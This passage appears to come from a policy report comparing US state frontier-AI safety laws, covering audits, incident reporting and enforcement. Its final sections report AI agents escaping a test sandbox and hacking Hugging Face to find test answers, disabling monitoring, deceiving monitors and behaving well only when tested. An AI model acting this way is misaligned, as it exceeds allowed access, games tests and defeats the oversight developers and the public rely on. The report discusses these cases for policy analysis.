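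California requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference (Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The words "in detail" may matter more, because the attorney general can seek a fine when a company fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with only one vague sentence on outside testing arguably does not comply.

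New York's act is weaker than California's in other ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees must rely on the state's general labor law. The act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this geographic limit may help the act survive a claim that it unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce.

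The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports. Nobody can yet judge how either will use its powers, because developers' duties do not begin until January.

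### The audit that New York does not require

The RAISE Act does not require large developers to hire an auditor, though some press accounts claim that it requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies as large. A developer must register when it becomes large. It must also explain in its safety framework how it uses outside assessors, and disclose how far they took part in assessing each new model.

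The claim may come from the March 2025 version, under which audits would have started when the act took effect or 90 days after a developer first qualified, whichever was later. But those audits would have been annual.

Other accounts contain related mistakes. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* told companies in March 2026 that they would have to "audit" their safety measures. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York passed an audit requirement and then dropped it after months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. The text that both chambers passed had no audit requirement, so opponents of audits had succeeded before Hochul's negotiations began. The three versions of the act have also confused lawyers. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says it describes the amended law, but it combines the new revenue threshold with the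 old definition of critical harm.

Gounardes tried to restore outside checks on May 15, 2026, less than two months after Hochul signed the amendment. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would make each large developer hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would assess whether the company had followed its safety framework and whether its public statements matched the findings, and would identify any parts of the framework that were too unclear to assess. Until 2029, a company could choose any verifier with which it had no financial ties. After that, it would have to use one accredited by the new office. The bill went to the Senate's technology committee.

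### Six months between passage and signature

On the day the bill passed, Gounardes asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seat belt or airbags, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). The comparison suited the June version, which required safeguards. The final act is closer to requiring a carmaker to publish its own seat belt policy and follow it.

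The New York governor's time limit for acting on a bill starts only when the legislature delivers it, which can be months after the vote. According to Open States, the legislature delivered the RAISE Act on December 9, almost six months after passing it. MultiState had predicted a "tsunami" of lobbying like the one against SB 1047, and technology companies did lobby Hochul during these months. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes put their spending in the millions. A political fund whose backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in November that it would campaign against Bores.

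The delay also gave Hochul an alternative. No state had a frontier AI law when the legislature voted in June, but by October California had one, signed by its governor and endorsed by Anthropic. An October edition of Gluck's comparison, made while the RAISE Act was still pending, shows large differences between the two texts. The New York bill had the ban and much larger fines, while California's law required transparency reports and protected whistleblowers.

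According to press reports, Hochul first proposed replacing almost the entire bill with California's wording. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from the California text but keep the 72-hour deadline and create the new office. Gluck's later chart is consistent with this account, describing most of the amendment's core provisions as identical or largely identical to California's. Gounardes presented the outcome as a win for himself and Bores over the technology companies' lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic also welcomed the law.

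### What conditional signing achieves

A veto would have forced the sponsors to start over. In California, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 led to a disclosure law, SB 53, a year later. Hochul reached nearly the same kind of law by rewriting the RAISE Act instead of vetoing it, and the sponsors gained a regulator that SB 53 does not provide.

Negotiating changes after a bill has passed reduces accountability. California's legislature made its cuts to SB 53 before the final vote, and public committee reports recorded what the trade groups had asked for. In New York, both chambers voted publicly for a ban on dangerous releases, and the governor then negotiated its removal in private. Members voted on the replacement in early 2026, but their leaders had already agreed to it, and rejecting it would have broken a promise to a governor who could veto their other bills. It is therefore hard to tell from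 the vote whether members wanted to give up the ban.

The governor also takes a risk, because the original text becomes law when she signs it. If the legislature had refused to pass the amendment, New York would have kept the ban and the $30 million fines. The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after becoming law. The amendment reached Hochul on March 20 and she signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. On a literal reading, the ban was therefore in force for about a week, which neither side can have intended.

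Whether Hochul weakened the RAISE Act or saved it depends on what she would otherwise have done. She probably would not have signed the June version unchanged, because she reportedly began by asking for a near-total rewrite. But she seems to have wanted a law, since she signed one eight days after President Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws. The sponsors got a better result than the most likely alternatives, which were a veto or a closer copy of SB 53.

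### Consistency or industry?

Officially, New York followed California to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in Mondaq). In *The new frontier*, David Botero and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, of a professional association for privacy and AI governance, call the result a "Sacramento Effect". The phrase usually suggests that California's stricter rules spread to other states, but in this case New York weakened a stricter bill to follow California's law.

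Consistency between states explains much of the amendment. Slightly different definitions of a frontier model or a safety framework in two states would create extra paperwork without making anyone safer. New York also adopted provisions that companies had no obvious reason to want, such as transparency reports and the lower casualty threshold, which suggests that the governor's office was not simply removing whatever industry disliked.

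But consistency with California's law does not explain the smaller fines, since a company can follow the same rules in both states even if the penalties differ. It also does not explain why New York left out California's whistleblower protections. Nor did it strictly require removing the ban, because a developer could have obeyed both the ban and SB 53. On these points the amendment served the companies, whether or not Hochul intended it to.

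A better argument for dropping the ban is that a New York judge who found a model too dangerous might have stopped its release across the country, since a developer would be unlikely to release a major model everywhere except New York. Hochul could reasonably have thought that one state should not have that power. But this argument does not apply to the incident reports. If developers had to report stolen weights before anyone was hurt, people in other states would benefit from the warning too.

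## Outside audits in Illinois and the stricter bills in Massachusetts and Michigan

California's legislature removed compliance audits from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's removed them from the RAISE Act. Illinois became the first state to require them when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Later that month, the Massachusetts Senate voted to require outside evaluations of the models as well. An audit bill has been before Michigan's House since June 2025 but has stalled.

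### What Illinois copied and what it added

Most of SB 315 resembles California's law. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework covering the same ten topics. The bill's transparency reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use, ban on misleading statements and definition of a critical safety incident are also close copies of California's.

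Other parts come from New York. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points to the registration-style disclosures and the fees that pay for the state's oversight. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the maximum fines also match New York's. But Illinois gave oversight to its emergency management agency, without New York's express power to demand further disclosures. The agency can only recommend changes to the law in an annual report.

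The enrolled text of SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack that injures nobody could therefore qualify if it causes enough property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Press accounts of the state bills disagree about how much damage counts as a catastrophe.

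Illinois also barred its cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The clause mentions only frontier models, so it would not by itself stop Chicago from regulating hiring software, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as reserving AI regulation in general to the state. Another clause lets developers comply by following equivalent federal rules that the state has designated. Those rules must include outside audits, so a federal law that required only disclosure would not release developers from the Illinois audit.

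### How the audit works

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show that it is competent, which includes having employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

These independence rules leave gaps. The act does not define "financial interest", which would surely include shares in the developer but might not include a large consulting contract. A developer can keep the same auditor indefinitely or replace one that it finds too strict. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor, although SB 1047 would have fined auditors who violated their duties.

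The auditor is entitled to see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not say that these restrictions must be reasonable, and an auditor that could not take notes would struggle to support its findings.

The audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and public statements. Because that section requires developers to follow their frameworks, the auditor must check what the company did as well as what it wrote. The audit does not cover the duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor might discover an unreported incident while checking the company's promises about responding to incidents,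 but it has no duty to look for one.

The auditor then writes a report that must:

- state whether the developer substantially complied
- describe any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- disclose the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest
- carry the lead auditor's signature

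The report does not have to identify promises that are too vague to check. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required this. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor could report compliance without warning readers that almost anything would comply.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact much the same information as under SB 53, even when officials ask to see the report. The act therefore guarantees the full report only to the auditor and the developer, which pays for it. A separate clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit.

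### Dates and fines

SB 315 takes effect in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Registration, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the ban on misleading statements |
| January 1, 2028 | Safety frameworks and annual audits |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the state's first annual report |

A company that becomes a large frontier developer after late 2027 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes the delayed audit requirement as part of a phase-in, but the duty to have a safety framework starts on the same day as the audit requirement. An auditor hired in January 2028 would therefore have hardly any record of compliance with Illinois law to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Developers will at least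 have followed California's similar rules for two years by then.

Only the Attorney General can seek the main fines, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to developers that fail to get an audit, publish a required document, report an incident or follow their safety framework, or that make misleading statements. An unfavorable audit is not a violation in itself, but it may reveal one. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped three tests it had promised in its framework, the maximum fine might be $1 million or $7 million, depending on whether a court counted one violation or three. Like SB 53, the act does not specify how to count violations, and the Attorney General would still have to prove the breach in court.

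SB 315 preserves injured people's existing rights to sue, including for negligence, but gives them no new ones. A good audit does not protect a developer from those lawsuits.

### Auditors who "don't exist"

Illinois legislators hardly disagreed about the bill. The Senate passed it on May 21 after four floor amendments, the first of which replaced the entire original text, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The House held a committee hearing on May 26 and voted the next day. The software company Airia (2026) gives the votes as 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Pritzker signed the bill as the legislature had passed it, without a rewrite like Hochul's in New York.

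Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315. According to a news report reposted on SoylentNews, Chris Lehane of OpenAI wanted similar laws in other states so that the company would not face a patchwork of different rules. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said that leading developers already did voluntarily what the law required, but that it would set a baseline for all of them. The report suggests that the large companies may benefit from rules that smaller rivals would find harder to meet. That is possible, but a company with less than $500 million in revenue does not need an audit, so start-ups would not bear that cost.

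The same report wrongly describes the audits as "third-party safety testing" of frontier models. This makes the law sound much stricter than it is, since an Illinois auditor may never need to run a model.

At the House hearing, industry groups mostly accepted the bill's goals but called the audits premature because nobody certified AI auditors. One opponent complained that the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist", according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026). The delay until 2028 partly addresses this objection by giving firms about a year and a half to prepare, but Illinois assigned nobody to write audit standards.

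The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion piece that welcomes the law, argues that nobody is yet fully equipped to do the work. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against its own written controls and can hire technical experts. Specialist AI laboratories have the expertise but test models rather than certify compliance. The law would let an accounting firm hire these laboratories as contractors, but someone would still have to devise an audit method that uses their expertise and meets professional standards. The article wrongly claims that the law forbids auditors to have research relationships with developers, since the ban covers only financial interests.

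The article also argues that new professions have often followed new technologies. An investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894, when electrical fires were destroying buildings and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe. He founded it to test the technology, which is closer to a model evaluation than to an Illinois audit. The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which the article also cites, are closer to SB 315 because they relied on auditors to examine companies.

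Adam Kovacevich, who leads the Chamber of Progress, objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors under a regime that was "all liability and no standards". The security concern is reasonable, though the act lets developers impose strict precautions. The liability complaint is weaker, because the fines are modest and auditors mostly check whether a company has kept promises it wrote itself.

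TechNet objected that auditors would make subjective judgments. They would, because they must decide whether a company has "substantially" complied and whether a deviation is "material". Financial auditors make similar judgments, but with far more precedent to guide them. A developer can reduce the problem by making precise promises, since "We will run this test before each release" leaves an auditor much less discretion than "we will test appropriately". An auditor's opinion also has no automatic legal effect, because only a court can impose the fines.

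Even the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, thought that "the states shouldn't be doing this". He preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Congress.

### A Republican bill in Michigan

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) would fix two weaknesses of the Illinois audit. It would require the auditor to identify any part of the safety framework that was too unclear to check. It would also let the Attorney General inspect the unredacted version of any document that the developer or auditor had redacted, including the audit report.

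The Michigan bill, however, is weaker on auditor independence. It requires a "reputable" outside auditor but does not prohibit financial ties to the developer or a fee that depends on the audit's result. Every year, large developers would have to hire an auditor that provides both compliance and technical expertise, and publish its report within 90 days.

Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every 90 days, covering the three months that ended 30 days earlier. For each type of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to assess whichever of its models, released or not, would be most dangerous without safeguards. If it released a more dangerous model than before, it would have to explain why. It would have to keep its test records for five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat the tests.

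The bill would require developers to describe in their frameworks when they would report incidents to the state, but it would not require them to report any. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation and could ask a court to intervene if a developer's activities posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The whistleblower rules cover contractors and unpaid advisers, but the fine for retaliation is at most $500. Employees could sue for damages, but they would have only 90 days to do so and would face a demanding standard of proof.

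The bill's threshold is more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 100 people. Summaries of the bill give the wrong dollar figure. The Gander Newsroom (2025) put it at $100 million, and *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a summary by the legislature's nonpartisan House Fiscal Agency, put it at $1 million.

Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced HB 4668 in June 2025. It drew support from both parties but soon faced gridlock, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicted that the bill and a companion bill on criminal uses of AI would drive development out of the state, probably to China or elsewhere in Asia. But the bill's definition of a large developer does not mention where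 the company is based, so leaving Michigan would not clearly exempt a company.

Lightner's own committee voted 10 to 0 in September 2025 to send HB 4668 to another committee, according to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025). A week later the House moved it again, this time to the Committee on Regulatory Reform. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) lists no later action.

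The bill now has almost no chance of passing this session. WKAR's *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window* (2026) reports that the first week of December 2026 was the House's last realistic opportunity to pass its own bills. Bills that fail must start again next year, when Republicans will no longer control the House, according to WKAR's *Michigan Legislature running out of time to pass housing bills* (2026). A new version would also need new dates, because the duties in HB 4668 were due to begin in January 2026.

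### Massachusetts would test the models

Senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, had been seeking a frontier AI law in Massachusetts since 2025. In July 2026 his proposals became part of a large economic development bill that also covered housing, defense and electric bicycles. At first the bill required safety frameworks but not outside audits, which a commission would consider, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. A week later, Senator Rush offered a much stricter amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

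The amendment would require an annual compliance audit in nearly the same words as the Illinois law, but starting in January 2027. It would also require large frontier developers to publish a report every 180 days on the catastrophic risks from their released models and from any substantially more capable models they used internally. The report would have to estimate the risk that remained after safeguards and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. Outside evaluators would then make their own assessment.

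Developers would need an evaluation at least every 120 days and would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. Under these deadlines, a developer that published reports less often could need more evaluations. If it published every 180 days, it would need about four a year, because evaluations tied only to its reports would be more than 120 days apart. If it published every 120 days, it could match each report with one evaluation and need only three. Five developers would need 15 to 20 evaluations a year, which is a lot for a small profession.

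The evaluators would assess each type of catastrophic risk, taking into account the models' abilities, likely threats and the developer's safeguards. They would also examine whether the models could automate AI research and whether this made other risks harder to control. They would review the developer's risk report and state where they disagreed with it. They would have access to the developer's most capable models, and the company would have to give reasonable answers to their questions.

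The evaluator would publish its own report and could redact only the categories of information the law allows. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer publishes the auditor's report.

The independence rules are stricter too. Auditors and evaluators could have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and would have to disclose their funding and other recent work for the company to the Attorney General. A small evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer might fail this test. The amendment would let developers pay only if no other funding was available. It would require the Attorney General to arrange public or pooled funding, though public money would depend on the legislature, and to write qualification standards and explore licensing. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes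 how California has begun to address the same conflict of interest with its own laws on evaluators.

The Senate passed the bill with the new requirements. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). Two years earlier, the company had thought prescriptive rules were premature.

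OpenAI wrote to the negotiators in August to ask that Massachusetts copy the Illinois law instead. Google also opposed the evaluations, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a newsletter that summarizes reporting by The Information. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations were like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months.

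OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. The amendment would not impose a delay, since it does not require an evaluation before a release, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Releases might still slow, because a company that feared a bad report could choose to wait, and supporting three or four evaluations a year would take up its safety staff's time.

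The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House passed its own version 148 to 2 without any rules on frontier AI, and six legislators, including Finegold, have been negotiating a compromise since July 30, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. Governor Maura Healey, whose original proposal did not include the AI rules, would also have to accept them.

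The negotiators have until January 5, 2027, when the session ends and unfinished bills lapse. In early December the House's chief negotiator, Representative Michlewitz, suggested legislators might not finish all twelve bills then in negotiation. His Senate counterpart was optimistic. Any agreement would probably have to postpone the start of the audits and evaluations, which the amendment sets for January 1.

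### What an audit finds and what an evaluation finds

Some invented cases illustrate why Massachusetts would require both checks.

| Problem | Compliance audit | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| The company skips a promised test, but the model is harmless | Should find it | Would probably miss it |
| The company runs every promised test, but the tests are too weak to reveal a dangerous ability | Could report full compliance | Could find the ability |
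| Too many employees can copy unreleased model weights, contrary to the framework | Should find it | Would miss it if evaluators examined only the model |
| The model behaves well only when it detects a test | Might find warning signs in company records | Could wrongly suggest that the model is safe |
| The company publicly plays down a worrying test result | Could compare the statement with the records | Could contradict the statement with new results |

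The second case is the most serious weakness of the Illinois law. Auditors there mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, so a developer with low standards can pass more easily than one that sometimes misses ambitious standards. Readers who took a clean audit as evidence of a safe model would be misled. An evaluator, by contrast, can assess a danger even if the developer never promised to look for it.

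But an evaluation tests a model at one time, under particular conditions. It does not show whether the company will protect the weights next month or follow its emergency plan when something goes wrong. Both depend on staff and procedures, which an auditor can examine through records and interviews. With current science, it is also much easier to check whether a company ran a promised test than to judge how much a model would help somebody build a biological weapon. TechNet's objection about subjective judgments therefore applies more strongly to the Massachusetts evaluations than to the Illinois audits.

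The two checks also differ in timing. A developer in Illinois could release a model just after one annual audit and replace it before the next. The auditor could still report that the company had broken its promises, but too late to warn people who had relied on the model. An evaluation every 120 days would be more likely to examine a model while people were still using it.

Neither check would force a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but a published evaluation could matter in a later negligence case. If an evaluator warned that a model could help with a biological attack and the developer left it unchanged, the developer would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

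## What SB 53 has produced in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers have written new documents to comply with it, and a watchdog has accused OpenAI of breaking it. As of early December 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have sought any fine under the act. He has instead sued OpenAI under older laws, after its AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems.

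### Separate documents for regulators

Some developers were publishing safety frameworks by 2023, before any law required it. The frameworks still differ a good deal, and SB 53 does not require companies to make them consistent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies define levels of risk differently and test their models at different intervals. Some plan for deleting a dangerous model's weights, while others would only pause its development.

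The law probably led some companies to write a second framework. OpenAI published one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. It serves as both OpenAI's safety framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the European Union's code of practice, which AI developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI might therefore have written something similar even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53.

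OpenAI also kept its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer to comply only with its statutory framework, so the Attorney General would probably find it harder to win a fine if OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI still could not lawfully mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

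*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks, reports that Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework and issued four versions of it between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic promises to publish a justification within 30 days of any material update, which is close to the wording of SB 53, and adds a list of changes, which the law does not require. But Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

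When Anthropic revised its voluntary framework in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into its compliance document. Zhu criticizes the company for not telling readers where to find them, and counts the move among the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. But the move may have made the commitments legally stronger, because the state can enforce the compliance document.

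### Changes that readers could miss

Earlier studies mostly scored frameworks at a single point in time. The most thorough, by Stelling and colleagues, assessed twelve developers against 65 criteria. Zhu collected every public version that could be found of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction.

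The eight revisions that came with an account of the changes contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these, and for another 134 they mentioned the general subject but not the substance or direction of the change. Together, these 252 changes were 64% of the total.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers also added entirely new commitments, and including these lowers the share to just under half. They did not clearly announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling in the speed of AI research. It removed the number but told readers it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

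Zhu also compared revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect.

| | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material changes that the developer did not clearly announce | 60% | 67% |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 78% | 72% |

These figures do not suggest that the law made revisions easier to follow, but they are weak evidence about its effects. The first row compares only three revisions with five. Zhu also traced the companies' main safety frameworks and used Anthropic's compliance document only to see where commitments had moved, so the study partly covers documents that SB 53 may not govern. AI models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, but matched more often on which changes it had not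 mentioned at all.

SB 53 requires only a justification for changes to a framework. The European code calls for a changelog stating how and why the framework changed, and requires companies to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. A general explanation can probably meet either the justification or the changelog requirement. Zhu proposes that developers also list every material change and its direction, which would take little effort.

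xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu found 44 material changes, 24 of them weakening, removing or relocating commitments. If that document was xAI's framework under SB 53, the lack of a justification may have broken the law. Zhu does not allege this, and xAI may have a separate compliance document, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### An ambiguous promise

The first public accusation of a breach came in February 2026. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the first of its models that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them.

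OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its wording was "ambiguous". It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had previously worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, did not find the wording ambiguous.

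Disclosure worked up to a point here. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and a safety report on the model. But the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has not publicly taken the matter further.

A court case would have depended on the meaning of OpenAI's framework, which the company wrote and could rewrite. Because the framework did not state exactly when the safeguards applied, OpenAI had a defense it would otherwise have lacked. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

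### Reports that the public cannot count

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal for reports of critical safety incidents and for large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The Cal OES web page that links to the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no figures on either. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, an incident report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

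The individual reports are confidential and the office's first annual summary is not due until 2027, so the public cannot yet know how many reports, if any, the office has received. CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that even the version for legislators may omit what companies regard as trade secrets.

No whistleblower case under SB 53 seems to have become public either. Employees may have had nothing to report, used the confidential channels, or been afraid to speak. Bonta has accused OpenAI of discouraging its staff from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). His office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to contact it.

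California is only beginning to settle some basic questions about how SB 53 should work, including how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). The writers know the system well, since Scott Singer and Tino Cuéllar also worked on California's 2025 expert report. Some of them now have a stake in it, as Cuéllar has joined Anthropic and another writer works at the Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. So far, most of that evidence is either confidential or similar to what companies already published.

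### The Hugging Face attack and the reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to the test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

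KQED concluded, probably correctly, that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, but its explanation leaves out part of the law. Three of the four definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, and press accounts mention no injuries and no damage close to $1 billion.

The fourth definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer, does not require any harm. It excludes only tests designed to provoke this deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, although KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the attack if its models had deceived the company during it. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI's models try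 to deceive the systems that monitor them.

The same wording produces different answers for other incidents that companies or the state described in 2026.

| Incident | Must the developer report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escape a hacking test and attack Hugging Face | Only if they deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Another unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts on the code-sharing site GitHub | Probably not, unless it deceived OpenAI in the same way |
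| Anthropic's Mythos model escapes after a researcher challenges it to | Probably not, since nobody was hurt and the researcher had invited the escape |
| OpenAI's models allegedly obtain non-public data from Australian government websites | Probably not, since no injury or catastrophic damage has been reported |
| Agents in use inside OpenAI suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Possibly, if this counts as deception and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

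The last case fits the law best, because the agents interfered with OpenAI's monitoring during internal use rather than in a test of deception. The developer still decides first whether the risk rose enough to require a report. If it doesn't report, the state may never learn that there was a decision to make. Members of the public can also file reports, but Hugging Face could hardly have explained why the attack qualified before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

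SB 1047's broader definition would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face attack. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because both states adopted nearly all of SB 53's definition.

A broader definition would not reveal incidents that companies fail to notice. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, other developers found similar cases that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their systems hacked into places they should not have. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. SB 53 does not require any particular monitoring during training and tests.

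### What prompted the disclosures

After the attack, OpenAI announced its role on July 21, published technical reports and notified affected organizations. Its review of past activity led to more announcements, including six incidents of behavior that CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* calls concerning. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI also found its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

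SB 53 probably did not require most of these announcements, though its ban on misleading statements may have encouraged them. But OpenAI had other strong reasons to be open. Hugging Face had already revealed the intrusion on July 16, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

The attack also seems a more likely cause of OpenAI's new precautions than the law. Weeks later, the company paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI described its new safeguards as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". It then asked California to require monitoring during development, which would impose similar costs on its rivals.

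SB 53 has not stopped companies from going back on their promises, which the law allows if they publish a justification. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models crossed certain limits.

### A lawsuit under older laws

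Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and issued a subpoena in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. Press accounts describe two claims, neither under SB 53.

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests had strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is for public nuisance, an old legal concept covering conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

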